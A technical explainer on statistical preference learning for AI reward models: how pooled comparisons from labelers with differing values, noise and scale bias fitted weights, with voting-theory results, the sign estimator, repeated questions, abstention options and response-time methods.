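The two halves of P are in the same position as Ruth and Omar. They could share underlying weights of 0.6 and 0.3 on the two values and differ in scale (1/3 and 5/3), or they could be equally noisy, with the second half caring five times as much about both values.

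In Q, scale alone can't explain the difference, because no multiplier turns weights of 0.9 and 0 into 0.3 and 0.6. Several answers from each labeler can therefore show that labelers' trade-off ratios differ, but not whether their scales differ too. If both halves' answers are equally noisy, the first half cares three times as much about honesty as the second. But if the second half's answers are three times as noisy, its underlying weights are 0.9 and 1.8, and the two halves care equally about honesty.

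Most applications of G-MNL assume that the deviations d_n are independent across attributes. Random scale is then the model's only source of correlation between weights, so the scale parameter absorbs whatever correlation exists. Hess and Train give the example of incentives for buying efficient appliances. People attracted by rebates may also be attracted by cheap loans, which raises the correlation between the two weights. People who dislike borrowing may want only rebates, which lowers it, and differences in scale raise it again. A correlation of 0.3 is the sum of all three effects, and researchers can't separate them using the data. A model with six values has 15 correlations, and this form of G-MNL describes them all with one parameter.

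A large improvement in fit doesn't show that a model has found differences in scale either. Hess and Rose tested this on the Danish travel data:

| Distribution of the weights | Separate random scale | Parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlated | No | 5 | −9,654.0 |
| Normal, correlated | Yes | 6 | −9,347.3 |
| Lognormal, independent | No | 4 | −9,462.8 |
| Lognormal, independent | Yes | 5 | −9,326.5 |
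| Lognormal, correlated | No | 5 | −9,326.7 |
| Lognormal, correlated | Yes | 6 | −9,323.9 |

Adding a random scale to the correlated normal model raised the log-likelihood by 307 for one extra parameter. This large improvement may reflect a better-shaped distribution rather than differences in travelers' consistency, because multiplying a normal variable by a lognormal one also changes the distribution's shape. The correlated lognormal model fitted even better, with fewer parameters and no separate scale, and adding a scale to it gained almost nothing.

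The independent lognormal model with a random scale and the correlated lognormal model without one fit equally well because they are the same model, apart from simulation error. Suppose the logarithms of the two weights have variances a² and b², and the logarithm of scale has variance c². Multiplying each weight by scale adds their logarithms, so the logarithms of the products have variances a² + c² and b² + c², and covariance c². The correlated model estimates these three quantities directly. Attributing c² to scale is an interpretation, and the model's fit is not evidence for it.

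The label can also affect the ratios. When Hess and Rose let only scale vary, so that everyone had the same trade-off between time and money, as in P, the estimated value of an hour fell from 37.91 to 8.65 Danish kroner. That model fitted far better than one with no variation, but much worse than the models that let the ratio vary.

### What can separate scale from values

The objection applies to scale that varies at random for unobserved reasons. An analyst can still model scale as a function of something measured, such as the length of the replies or the time the labeler spent on them. If scale is exp(b × minutes), a positive b means that all the coefficients grow by the same proportion as labelers spend longer on a pair. The analyst can test this model against one in which minutes change each weight separately.

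Careful readers might have different values as well as more consistent choices. If people who take longer care more about both honesty and kindness, the model will represent the difference as greater consistency. Hess and Train make the same criticism of studies that link demographic traits to a random scale.

Researchers can also measure attentiveness separately, for instance with attention checks or questions about how seriously people took the task. Hess and Rose point to work in which one unobserved variable affects both a person's scale and their answers to separate questions about engagement with the survey. These answers help separate scale from the weights, provided that engagement doesn't also change what people value. Another option is to ask the same person the same question twice.

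Without such data, Hess and Train advise estimating all the correlations between weights without trying to identify their causes. Any constants in the model must also vary across labelers. If the model uses one coefficient for every labeler's tendency to favor the reply listed first, that coefficient can't rise and fall with the others, so the model doesn't allow for differences in scale. A latent class model avoids this problem if each class has its own full set of coefficients. Versions that add separate scale groups within the classes can fit better, but they don't separate scale from values either.

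### Random weights expressed as ratios

With fixed weights, replacing h with the ratio w = h/k to put the model in units of kindness did not change the fit. Hess proves that the same holds for latent class models, because each class is an ordinary logit model that can be converted separately. After conversion, population P has a kindness weight of 0.1 in one class and 0.5 in the other, and a ratio of 2 in both.

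The conversion fails if a class has a weight of zero on the numeraire. The first half of Q doesn't care about kindness, so no number of kindness points makes up for a point of honesty. Using honesty as the unit solves this, because the ratio of the kindness weight to the honesty weight is 0 for the first half and 2 for the second.

In a mixed logit, the analyst chooses distributions for h and k in the ordinary form and for w and k in the ratio form. Papers often report that one form fits better than the other. Hess lists four in which the ordinary form fit better and four in which the ratio form did, though some of the differences were small. He attributes the differences to the distributions the researchers chose, and in particular to assuming independence, because assuming that h and k are independent is different from assuming that w and k are.

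If the ratio w is independent of k, then h = w × k tends to be large whenever k is large. People who care more about kindness must also care more about honesty, with a covariance of

Cov(h, k) = (average of w) × (variance of k)

In P, the extreme case, the ratio is always 2 and the variance of k is 0.04, so the two weights have a covariance of 0.08 and a correlation of 1.

If h and k are independent instead, people who care more about kindness tend to have a lower ratio of honesty to kindness. For lognormal weights whose logarithms have equal variance, the correlation between log k and log(h/k) is −0.71. Assuming independence is therefore a claim about how people's values are related, and analysts make that claim when they use software that assumes independence by default and leave the setting unchanged.

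The two versions are again the same model if the distributions are lognormal and all the correlations are estimated. Since ln h = ln k + ln w, each pattern of correlations among the logarithms in one version corresponds to exactly one pattern in the other. Hess shows that even the simulated likelihoods are identical if both versions use the same random draws and put the numeraire first in the ordering.

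Neither kind of independence fits Q, where people who care more about honesty care less about kindness and the correlation between the weights is −1. An analyst who assumed a positive ratio independent of k would rule out that disagreement before looking at any answers.

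## What comparisons pooled from many labelers recover

Latent class and mixed logit models estimate how people differ mainly from the pattern of each person's answers. Developers of reward models usually ignore that pattern. They pool the comparisons from all their labelers and fit one Bradley-Terry model, as if a single person had given every answer. If labelers differ, the fitted weights must be some blend of theirs, but they generally don't equal the average of everyone's weights. A weighted sum using the average weights would give the labelers' average utility from any reply.

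### Labelers with firm preferences count for less

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out the blend for attribute differences that follow a normal distribution centered on zero. Let b be one labeler's list of weights and x the list of attribute differences in a pair. The labeler picks the first reply with probability σ(b·x), where σ is the logit curve and b·x is the usual weighted sum. Maximum likelihood matches the attribute totals of the chosen replies, so with unlimited data the fitted weights B satisfy

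E[σ(B·x) × x] = E[σ(b·x) × x]

Here E is an average over pairs and, on the right, over labelers too. A result called Stein's lemma simplifies both sides. If x is normal with covariance matrix Σ, the average of σ(b·x) × x equals Σb times the average slope of the curve, σ′(b·x). Applying this to each side and canceling Σ leaves

B × E[σ′(B·x)] = E[s(b) × b]

where s(b) is the average of σ′(b·x) over all pairs for a labeler with weights b. The factor multiplying B is a single positive number, so the fitted weights are proportional to an average of individual weights in which each labeler counts in proportion to s(b). The slope of the logit curve is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for someone who is torn and close to zero for someone who nearly always picks the same reply.

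Suppose honesty and kindness differences are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. Half the labelers care only about honesty, with a weight of 3, and half care only about kindness, with a weight of 0.6. The average weights are 1.5 for honesty and 0.3 for kindness, a ratio of 5. But s(b) is 0.115 for the honesty group and 0.231 for the kindness group, so the fitted weights are proportional to 0.115 × 3 = 0.345 and 0.231 × 0.6 = 0.139. Their ratio is 2.5, half the correct value, and more data would not fix the error.

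The people who care most still influence the result of this procedure, but beyond a certain point it no longer matters how much they care. For very firm labelers, s(b) shrinks in inverse proportion to the size of b, so the product s(b) × b levels off instead of vanishing. In the example, a labeler who cares only about honesty contributes 0.345 with a weight of 3 and could never contribute more than 0.40. Aouad and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that in the limit the procedure ignores the people who care most.

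### A small gain for many and a large loss for a few

Suppose that adding a certain kind of remark to a chatbot's replies raises utility by 1 for 70% of users and lowers it by 10 for the other 30%. The average change is then 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. In comparisons, users in the larger group choose the reply with the remark 73.1% of the time, and those in the smaller group almost never do. Overall, the reply with the remark wins 0.7 × 73.1% = 51.2% of comparisons, so the reward model assigns the remark a positive reward of about 0.05.

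If the smaller group lost 1,000 instead of 10, the average would fall to −299.3, but the remark would still win 51.2% of the time. The last stage of RLHF can also magnify the tiny reward, as it did with Ruth's slight preference for the honest reply. With a penalty strength λ of 0.01, a model that starts by adding the remark half the time would end up adding it 99% of the time.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a more realistic version, in which a chatbot helps American high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a federal aid program for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly improves its answers for most users but seriously harms those who need the money.

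### The reward model as a vote count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also consider reward models that can give each reply its own score instead of computing it as a weighted sum of attributes. They prove that if all pairs are equally likely to appear in the data, the fitted rewards rank replies by Borda count, which is the share of comparisons a reply wins, averaged over the other replies. The Borda voting rule ranks candidates in the same way.

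This follows from the matching condition, which here requires the model to predict each reply's total number of wins correctly. If reply A has a higher reward than reply B, the model predicts that A does better than B against every opponent, so A's actual total must be higher too.

The Borda winner may not be the majority's favorite. Suppose 60% of labelers rank three replies A, B, C, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and all of them always choose accordingly. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, an average of 70%, so B gets the highest reward although most labelers think A is best. A would have come first if the developer had never sampled C. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the Borda count respects unanimous preferences but not pairwise majorities, and that a reward that is linear in fixed features can't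 always reproduce the Borda ranking.

A reply's Borda count also equals its average percentile across the labelers' individual rankings of all replies. A reply that someone finds disastrous therefore counts no worse than one they narrowly rank last. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order still agrees with average utility if each person's departures from the average are independent and identically distributed across replies. The remark violates that condition because a minority has a very large loss on one option.

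### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues propose replacing the usual loss with one that ignores predicted probabilities:

L(θ) = −E[(2Y − 1) × sign(θ·x)]

Here Y is 1 if the labeler chose the first reply and 0 otherwise, and the squares of the weights in θ sum to 1. Minimizing this loss means correctly predicting as many of the labelers' choices as possible, as in Manski's maximum score estimator. The new part is a reason for using this approach on data pooled from labelers who differ.

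This result assumes that labelers' weights are distributed symmetrically around the population average. If a labeler's weights are m + e, where m is the average and e is that person's deviation from it, then e and −e must be equally common. When two replies differ in their attributes by x, the share of labelers who choose the first is the average of σ(m·x + e·x). If m·x is zero, opposite deviations cancel and the share is exactly one half. The share rises with m·x, so it is above one half whenever the first reply has the higher average utility. The true average weights therefore predict the majority choice on every pair. If attribute differences vary continuously in every direction around zero, only weights proportional to the true average do this, so the method recovers the ratios of the average weights but not their size.

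In a test population from Aouad and colleagues, half the labelers put a weight of 2 on honesty and −1 on kindness, and the other half put 0 on honesty and 1 on kindness. The average weights are 1 for honesty and 0 for kindness, and the two groups differ from these averages by equal and opposite amounts. With the same normally distributed attribute differences as before, the ordinary fit gives kindness 23% of honesty's weight, because the labelers who like kindness have weaker preferences overall and so count for more. The sign estimator correctly gives kindness zero weight.

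The assumption holds for a mixed logit with normally distributed weights, but not for one with lognormal weights, which fitted the Danish travel survey better. It also fails for the chatbot's remark, which 70% of users value at 3.3 above the average of −2.3 and 30% value at 7.7 below it. The remark wins 51.2% of comparisons, so the sign estimator favors it too.

As with maximum score, the error shrinks only at a rate of about n^(−1/3) for n answers. This rate does not worsen as attributes are added, as it usually does for methods that estimate the whole distribution of weights. Finding the exact minimum is computationally intractable in general, so Aouad and colleagues replaced the sign function with a smooth curve that they made steeper during training.

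The researchers tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini played these personas and estimated how likely each was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. The researchers fitted weights on 2,880 text features to each persona, treated the average of these weights as the truth, and generated labels. The angle between the estimated and true average weights fell from 63° with the standard method to 41° with the sign estimator, where 0° is a perfect match and 90° means no relation. Disagreement with choices based on the true average fell from 12% to 8%. When the researchers exaggerated the differences between personas, disagreement fell from 18% to 11%. With two classes, a latent class model that used the record of who gave each answer beat the standard method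 but did not beat the sign estimator. An error of 41° is still large for anyone who wants the weights themselves, and the personas' disagreements may not resemble those of real labelers.

### What no method can recover

If every user gained 0.05 from the remark, it would also win about 51.2% of comparisons. Pooled answers about this pair look the same in both populations, even though the average utility is positive in this one and −2.3 in the other.

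Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much such ambiguity can cost. They put every user's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiply them by a number β before applying the logit formula, so a higher β means more decisive choices. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility it delivers, in the worst possible population. They prove that if each user answers only one comparison and there are many replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

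(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

At β = 5 this bound is about 2.5. The proof constructs a case where the data can't distinguish a good reply from worse ones. Suppose 4.8% of users have a utility of 1 for reply A and 0 for every other reply, while the rest have 0 for A and 0.02 for each other reply. The minority's strong preference for A exactly offsets the majority's faint preference against it, so every pair splits 50–50. A has an average utility of 0.048 and the others have 0.019, but the data don't show which reply is A, so a method can only guess. Collecting several answers from each user could help identify A. Even then, the same bound applies to every rule that rarely picks a reply that loses to all the others, which includes most standard voting rules.

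Without a limit on how far the model may move from its starting point, standard RLHF picks the Borda winner. Its distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the bound above squared (6.4 at β = 5). Nash learning from human feedback searches for a mix of replies that wins at least half its comparisons against any other mix. Its distortion is lower, exactly matching the bound.

When training limits how far the model can move from its starting point, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in β. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, nearly all comparisons involve a reply C that the starting model almost never produces. The rewards of A and B then depend on how often labelers prefer each to C, and a tiny minority of labelers who love B can push its reward above A's. The trained model can't move to C, so it produces B, even though A has a far higher average utility. Nash learning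 keeps its guarantee in this setting. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots with the same Bradley-Terry fit, so its top model could be much less useful on average than one ranked below it.

### The hidden voting rule and incentives to lie

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) describes pooled training as a lottery. The fitted model gives each person the same average utility as a system that, for each query, draws a labeler at random and copies that labeler's choice. This again follows from the matching condition, because if utility is a weighted sum of attributes, the totals that the model reproduces determine everyone's average utility. The result assumes that users' queries resemble the training queries and that the model picks replies with the fitted probabilities.

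If labelers always gave the same answer to the same query, this lottery would give them no reason to lie, because each answer is a vote on one query and a false vote can only help the reply they like less. Labelers whose answers vary can gain by exaggerating. Ruth, who picks reply A over B 57.4% of the time, could pull the model further towards A by picking it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a labeler always gains by answering as if all their weights were larger, and that the gain grows with the exaggeration.

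Developers usually then optimize the reward, which pushes the model towards the top-ranked reply, so labelers may gain by misreporting which reply they prefer. This is a known weakness of the Borda count, which Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out. In the example with three replies, the 60% who like A best could pretend to prefer C to B. B's average win share would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would come first with 60%, ahead of C with 50%.

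Knowing who gave each answer doesn't remove the problem. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) examined a method designed for labelers with different preferences in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They show that a single dishonest labeler can make its result almost arbitrarily bad by overstating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. They also prove that with k labelers, any method that never rewards lying can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average utility. Their proof uses a classic voting theorem, which says that such a method must either always follow one fixed labeler or always choose between the same two options. Under additional assumptions, they come close to achieving both honesty and good performance by estimating each labeler's weights separately and taking the median, which limits the effect of an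 extreme report.

### Distributions of preference strength

Some training methods try to represent differences between labelers without knowing who they are. Standard DPO gives every comparison the same strength β, so the chance of the observed choice is σ(β × Δr), where Δr is the model's reward gap between the chosen and rejected replies. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, borrow from mixed logit and draw β from a distribution that the training estimates along with the language model. The loss for one comparison becomes

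−ln E[σ(β × Δr)]

with the average taken over β. They tried a lognormal distribution, approximated with 16 random draws per update, and a gamma distribution, for which the average has an exact formula. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the trained models' replies with those of a model that had not been trained on preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version won.

| Dataset | Language model | DPO | Lognormal | Gamma |
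|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Pythia-2.8B | 51.1 | 59.6 | 62.3 |
| PRISM | Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
| Community Alignment | Pythia-2.8B | 35.9 | 41.2 | 47.6 |
| Community Alignment | Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7 | 70.8 | 67.5 |
| Anthropic HH | Pythia-2.8B | 69.3 | 71.7 | 58.2 |
| Anthropic HH | Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6 | 73.8 | 54.9 |

The lognormal version never did worse than DPO, and its largest gain was on PRISM, a dataset built to capture disagreement about values. The gamma version did best on PRISM but fell 11 to 17 points below DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The estimated spread of β shrank quickly on Anthropic's data and stayed wider on the other two datasets. Imai and colleagues interpret this spread as a measure of how much preference strength varies in each dataset.

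Pooled data can't confirm that interpretation. Each comparison has its own draw of β, so its distribution affects the likelihood only through the shape of the curve that links reward gaps to choice percentages. Labelers who all had the same preference strength but occasionally made large errors could produce the same curve.

The method also can't represent people who want opposite things. Because β is always positive, every labeler in the model ranks the replies in the same order, and the remark's 51.2% looks like a slight preference that everyone shares. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly raters respond to a common idea of quality and leave out disagreement about what quality is.

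Siththaranjan and colleagues give each reply a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In one version, reply A has mean m(A) and standard deviation s(A), and the probability that it beats B is

P(A preferred) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They tested the idea on Anthropic's data, which combines separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. The share of variation in scores that the replies themselves explained was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when the researchers combined them, so the method noticed that something was missing.

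Learning a distribution of scores for each reply can be useful for safety. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into ignoring its safety training. A version that learned a distribution and judged each reply by its lowest 1% of scores did so for 13.4%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. A wide distribution is a reason to look more closely at a reply, but it may reflect either a conflict between values or careless labeling.

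### Average utility or votes

Calling the pooled estimate biased assumes that average utility is the right target. Aouad and colleagues defend that target with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If individuals and society both follow the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every individual is, then society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Treating people equally makes the weights equal. Aouad and colleagues concede that the theorem concerns preferences over gambles, whereas their utilities concern outcomes that are certain.

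The more serious difficulty is the unit of utility. As with Jill and Omar, fitted weights show whose preference is stronger only if both people's choices are equally noisy, and averaging the weights assumes that everyone's are. The users who dislike the remark lose 10 in units of their own noise. If their noise has a tenth of the spread of everyone else's, they lose just 1 in the common unit, and the average change is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Every choice would be the same, but the reward model would now be right to favor the remark. The scale from 0 to 1 that Gölz and colleagues use also rests on an assumption about how to compare people.

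Voting rules avoid this assumption because they use only the shares of people who prefer one reply to another, so they can't give extra weight to a student who depends on a Pell Grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues think extra weight would be better in that case, but they warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Those who prefer votes still have to choose a voting rule. Majorities can form a cycle, preferring red to green, green to blue and blue to red, and no set of reward scores can reproduce that. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that cycles become almost certain as the pool of labelers grows, if nothing restricts their preferences. Maximal lotteries, the voting rule that corresponds to Nash learning, randomizes among the options in a cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025)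 reports an experiment with cyclic preferences over three colors, in which a model trained this way named each color about a third of the time, while a model trained with RLHF named one arbitrary color. Both methods count only the labelers' votes, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that an unrepresentative group of contractors does not speak for society.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest maximizing average utility on the condition that nobody does worse than if the model chose at random. Calculating the average requires comparing utility between people, but checking the condition doesn't, because it depends only on whether each person gains or loses by their own standards. In data from 2,387 annotators, some people did worse than under random choice whether the model maximized average utility, followed pooled RLHF or copied random labelers. Adding the condition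 protected them but lowered average utility. To apply the condition, a developer needs an estimate of each person's weights, which pooled comparisons don't provide.

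## Extra data that separates disagreement from noise

Suppose 1,000 labelers each choose once between the same two replies, and the answers split 50–50. Everyone may be torn and might answer differently tomorrow. Half may firmly prefer one reply and half the other. Or most may prefer not to choose, and click at random because they have to answer. A developer would want to average out the noise in the first case, adapt the model to each user in the second, and ask a better question in the third.

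Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous answers to such a question can't distinguish these cases. Call a labeler's chance of preferring A minus their chance of preferring B their lean, which runs from −1 to 1. Three numbers then describe the population's response to one question. The average lean is μ, the variance of leans across labelers is τ, and the average chance of not wanting to choose is α. If reluctant labelers toss a fair coin when forced to answer, the share choosing A is (1 + μ)/2. Forced choices therefore reveal μ, but τ and α can take any non-negative values that satisfy

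α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

At a 50–50 split, μ is 0, but τ and α could still take different values. Torn labelers have τ = 0 and α = 0, two firm camps have τ = 1 and α = 0, and people who don't want to choose have τ = 0 and α = 1. A less even split is nearly as ambiguous. If A wins 57.4% of the time, as many as 85% of the answers could be coin tosses.

The theorem treats each question separately and assumes nothing about utility. An analyst who assumes logit noise and a weighted sum of attributes can learn more by combining questions, but *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that even the average reward can't be learned from anonymous preferences. Analysts can instead collect data beyond one forced choice per person.

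### Asking the same person twice

If a labeler chooses A with probability p, two independent answers from that labeler disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). Two answers from different labelers disagree more often if p varies between labelers. The gap between the two rates is twice the variance of p, which equals τ/2. The gap therefore measures lasting disagreement on that question.

Comparing population P, where people differ only in scale, with population Q, where they differ in values, shows how much extra data can reveal about the choice between replies A and B.

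| Population | Share choosing A | Two people disagree | One person's two answers disagree | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 57.4% | 48.9% | 48.4% | 0.005 |
| Q | 54.5% | 49.6% | 30.0% | 0.196 |

If 100 people answer twice, the standard error of the within-person rate is about 5 percentage points, which is usually small enough to tell P from Q. Showing that P's gap is not exactly zero would require more than 40,000 people.

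The gap can be large even when people's values don't conflict. When one reply is 4 points more honest than the other and equally kind, the two halves of P choose it 69.0% and 98.2% of the time. The gap rises to 0.043, although everyone in P has the same trade-off ratio and both halves favor the same reply. Saravanan and colleagues add that lasting differences may also come from labelers interpreting the task differently.

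The method assumes that a labeler's two answers are independent, given the labeler and the question. Memory breaks this assumption. If 40% of P's labelers remember their first answer and repeat it, within-person disagreement falls to 29.1% and the gap rises to 0.20, about the same as Q's. Leaving a few days between the two answers and mixing in other questions should help. The analyst should also swap the order of the replies, because people who always click on the left and those who always click on the right would otherwise look like two groups that firmly disagree.

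Each repeated question requires an extra answer, but a developer can repeat just a sample of the questions. The developer needs to link a person's two answers but doesn't need the person's name. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reports that even minimal information about labelers can produce first-order improvements in training, and that full feedback from each type of user makes it possible to learn the best policy for the average reward.

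### Letting people decline to choose

An option to decline reveals α directly, and the difference between the shares choosing A and B reveals μ. The option doesn't reveal τ, because one answer per person can't show whether the people who chose would make the same choice again.

Forcing an answer can even hide which reply more people prefer. Suppose 26% of labelers prefer A, 44% prefer B and 30% would rather not choose. If the reluctant labelers pick A 80% of the time because it comes first, A gains 24 points and B gains 6, producing a 50–50 split. The theorem's assumption that these labelers choose as if by a fair coin is therefore optimistic.

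A single "can't choose" button still groups people who find the replies equally good with people who can't compare them. Someone torn between honesty and kindness may belong to the second group. Separate buttons can show how many people are in each group, if labelers use them as intended. The main drawback is that people may decline to choose just to save effort, which would make α look too high.

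Saravanan and colleagues simulated a developer who asks for richer feedback if α is above 0.15, personalizes if only τ is above 0.15, and otherwise treats the disagreement as noise. Only data with both repeats and abstentions reliably led to the right decision in all three cases. By their formulas, guaranteeing the right decision on one question with 95% confidence takes about 9,100 repeated pairs, 36,300 ordinary answers and 570 answers with an option to decline, if α and τ are both at least 0.13 from the threshold. These worst-case bounds are far larger than the samples used in the simulations, but they suggest that reluctance takes fewer answers to measure than lasting disagreement.

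Ties can also enter the choice model itself. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *TODO*, extend the Bradley-Terry model in this way for training language models. In one simple version of such a model, a labeler declares a tie when the total utilities of the two replies differ by less than some threshold c. The chance of a tie is then

P(tie) = σ(c − d) − σ(−c − d)

where σ is the logit curve and d is the systematic utility gap. This could help with the puzzle of Omar, whose fitted weights are double Ruth's. With c = 0.2, Ruth declares a tie on 10% of evenly matched pairs. If Omar cares twice as much as she does, he also declares a tie on 10% of them. If he has half her noise instead, the same threshold is twice as large relative to his noise, and he declares a tie on 20%. But the comparison only works if Ruth and Omar share the same threshold in units of utility, which their choices can't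 confirm.

### Choosing among three replies

Suppose half of the labelers give honesty a weight of 1 and the other half give it a weight of −1. If each labeler compares only one pair of replies, and the replies differ only in honesty, the pooled answers will look the same as if every labeler were indifferent. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) shows that having each person choose once among three replies can resolve this ambiguity.

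When three equally kind replies have 0, 1 and 2 points of honesty, people who don't care about honesty choose each one a third of the time. In the divided population, one camp chooses them 9.0%, 24.5% and 66.5% of the time, and the other camp's percentages are in the reverse order. The overall shares are 37.8%, 24.5% and 37.8%. The middle reply is chosen least often because each camp prefers one of the extremes.

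In general, when one reply becomes slightly more honest, the first-order change in its share is proportional to the average honesty weight. The second-order change is proportional to the average squared weight times p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), where p is each reply's share when all are equally good. This second-order change is zero with two replies, because p is 1/2, but not with three, so choices among three replies contain information about the spread of weights.

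The full theorem, by Fox and colleagues, assumes logit noise, attributes that vary continuously (here around zero), and weights unrelated to the replies people see. As Chidambaram and colleagues state it, each choice must also offer at least three replies, and the weights must not be spread too widely. Specifically, if m(l) is the average of the weights' size raised to the power l, then m(l) must be finite for every l and grow slowly enough that the sum of m(l)^(−1/l) over all l is infinite.

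Normal and uniform distributions meet the last condition, but the lognormal, which fitted the Danish travel data well, does not. If the middle reply resembles both of the others, correlated noise could lower its share even when everyone has the same weights. The logit model assumes there is no such correlation.

Having each person compare many varied pairs of options would also identify that person's weights, but the number of pairs must grow with the number of attributes. Collecting enough pairs is feasible for two attributes, such as honesty and kindness, but not for the thousands of features inside a reward model.

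To train on such data, Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, which combines DPO with the expectation-maximization algorithm used for latent class models. Each class has its own copy of the language model instead of its own set of weights, and DPO retrains that copy in every round.

The test used simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person chose once from two or three phrases, such as "act wild and crazy". The table gives the percentage accuracy for each group, using the best-matching model where there were several.

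| Training method | First group | Its opposite | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| EM-DPO with pairs | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| EM-DPO with three options | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate models, groups known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Offering three options improved the results for the opposite groups, as the theory predicts, but the third group did slightly worse. The results also remained far below what was possible with known groups. The phrases had trait scores of only −1, 0 or 1, so the experiment didn't meet the theorem's condition on continuous attributes.

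A second test used national opinion polls to simulate 1,500 people from four countries, each answering 32 questions. EM-DPO was more accurate than a pooled model for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. The researchers also trained a single model to limit the most any group would lose by not having its own model. That loss was 1.73 units of reward, compared with 3.18 for the pooled model. Such a model is useful when a developer doesn't know which group a new user belongs to.

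### Why response times help

People usually decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Psychologists have found this pattern in judgments about which of two numbers is larger and in choices between favorite colors. A fast answer is therefore evidence of a strong preference, and developers can easily record response times.

In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) start from the result that, without assumptions about the noise, choice shares cannot be used to tell which option has the higher average utility. Option A may be slightly better than B most of the time but have a lower average utility because it is much worse the rest of the time. They then assume that a larger momentary utility gap always produces a faster answer, without specifying how much faster. Under this assumption, A's average utility is at least as high as B's if, at every moment after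 the question appears, at least as many people have already chosen A as B.

The proof uses the fact that everyone who answers within some time t has a utility gap of at least some size v. If A leads among these people at every t, then for every v, gaps of at least v are at least as common in favor of A as in favor of B. Summing over all v shows that the average gap can't favor B.

In the example of the chatbot's remark, which 70% of users like slightly and 30% hate, the users who hate it would answer quickly. The reply without the remark would therefore lead at first, even though the reply with it wins overall. The test would then be inconclusive, which is better than a wrong result.

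If the noise is symmetric, an analyst can also use response times to infer preferences between replies that nobody has compared. Suppose people choose reply Z over X with probability p, where p is above one half. By symmetry, the utility gap exceeds twice its average with probability 1 − p. Larger gaps produce faster choices, so the response time at twice the average gap is the (1 − p)/p quantile of the times of people who chose Z. At p = 0.8, this is the 25th percentile. If the corresponding time for Z against Y is shorter, Z's average lead over Y is larger than its lead over X, so X is better than Y. If the noise also has the same distribution in every pair, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can predict the exact share of people who would choose X over Y.

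### Estimating average weights from choices and times

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a more specific model from psychology, the drift-diffusion model. A labeler's evidence starts at zero and drifts at a speed v, the utility difference between A and B, with random fluctuations along the way. The labeler chooses A if the evidence reaches b first and B if it reaches −b first. The choice probability is again logit:

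P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

Choices identify only the product of caution, b, and strength of preference, v. Average response time, (b/v) × tanh(bv), makes it possible to estimate them separately. If Ruth has b = 1 and v = 0.15, she chooses A 57.4% of the time and takes 0.99 units of time on average. If Omar cares twice as much as Ruth, his v is 0.3 and he takes 0.97 units. If he is instead twice as cautious, his b is 2 and he takes 3.9 units. Response times can therefore distinguish caring more from deciding more carefully if the evidence fluctuates equally for both people. The model sets that fluctuation to 1 by convention, so comparisons between people still depend on this assumption.

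Echenique and colleagues assume that all labelers share the same b but differ in their weights. They estimate b from how rare very fast answers are. They then derive a function of response time, w(t), that gives an unbiased estimate of v from a single answer. The estimate is w(t) if the labeler chose A and −w(t) if the labeler chose B. At b = 1, w(t) is about 3.0 for an answer after 0.25 units of time and only 0.16 for an answer after 1 unit. An ordinary linear regression of these signed values on the attribute differences estimates the population's average weights, even with one anonymous answer per person. With unlimited data, the method finds the reply with the highest average utility, which no method can guarantee from single anonymous choices without response times.

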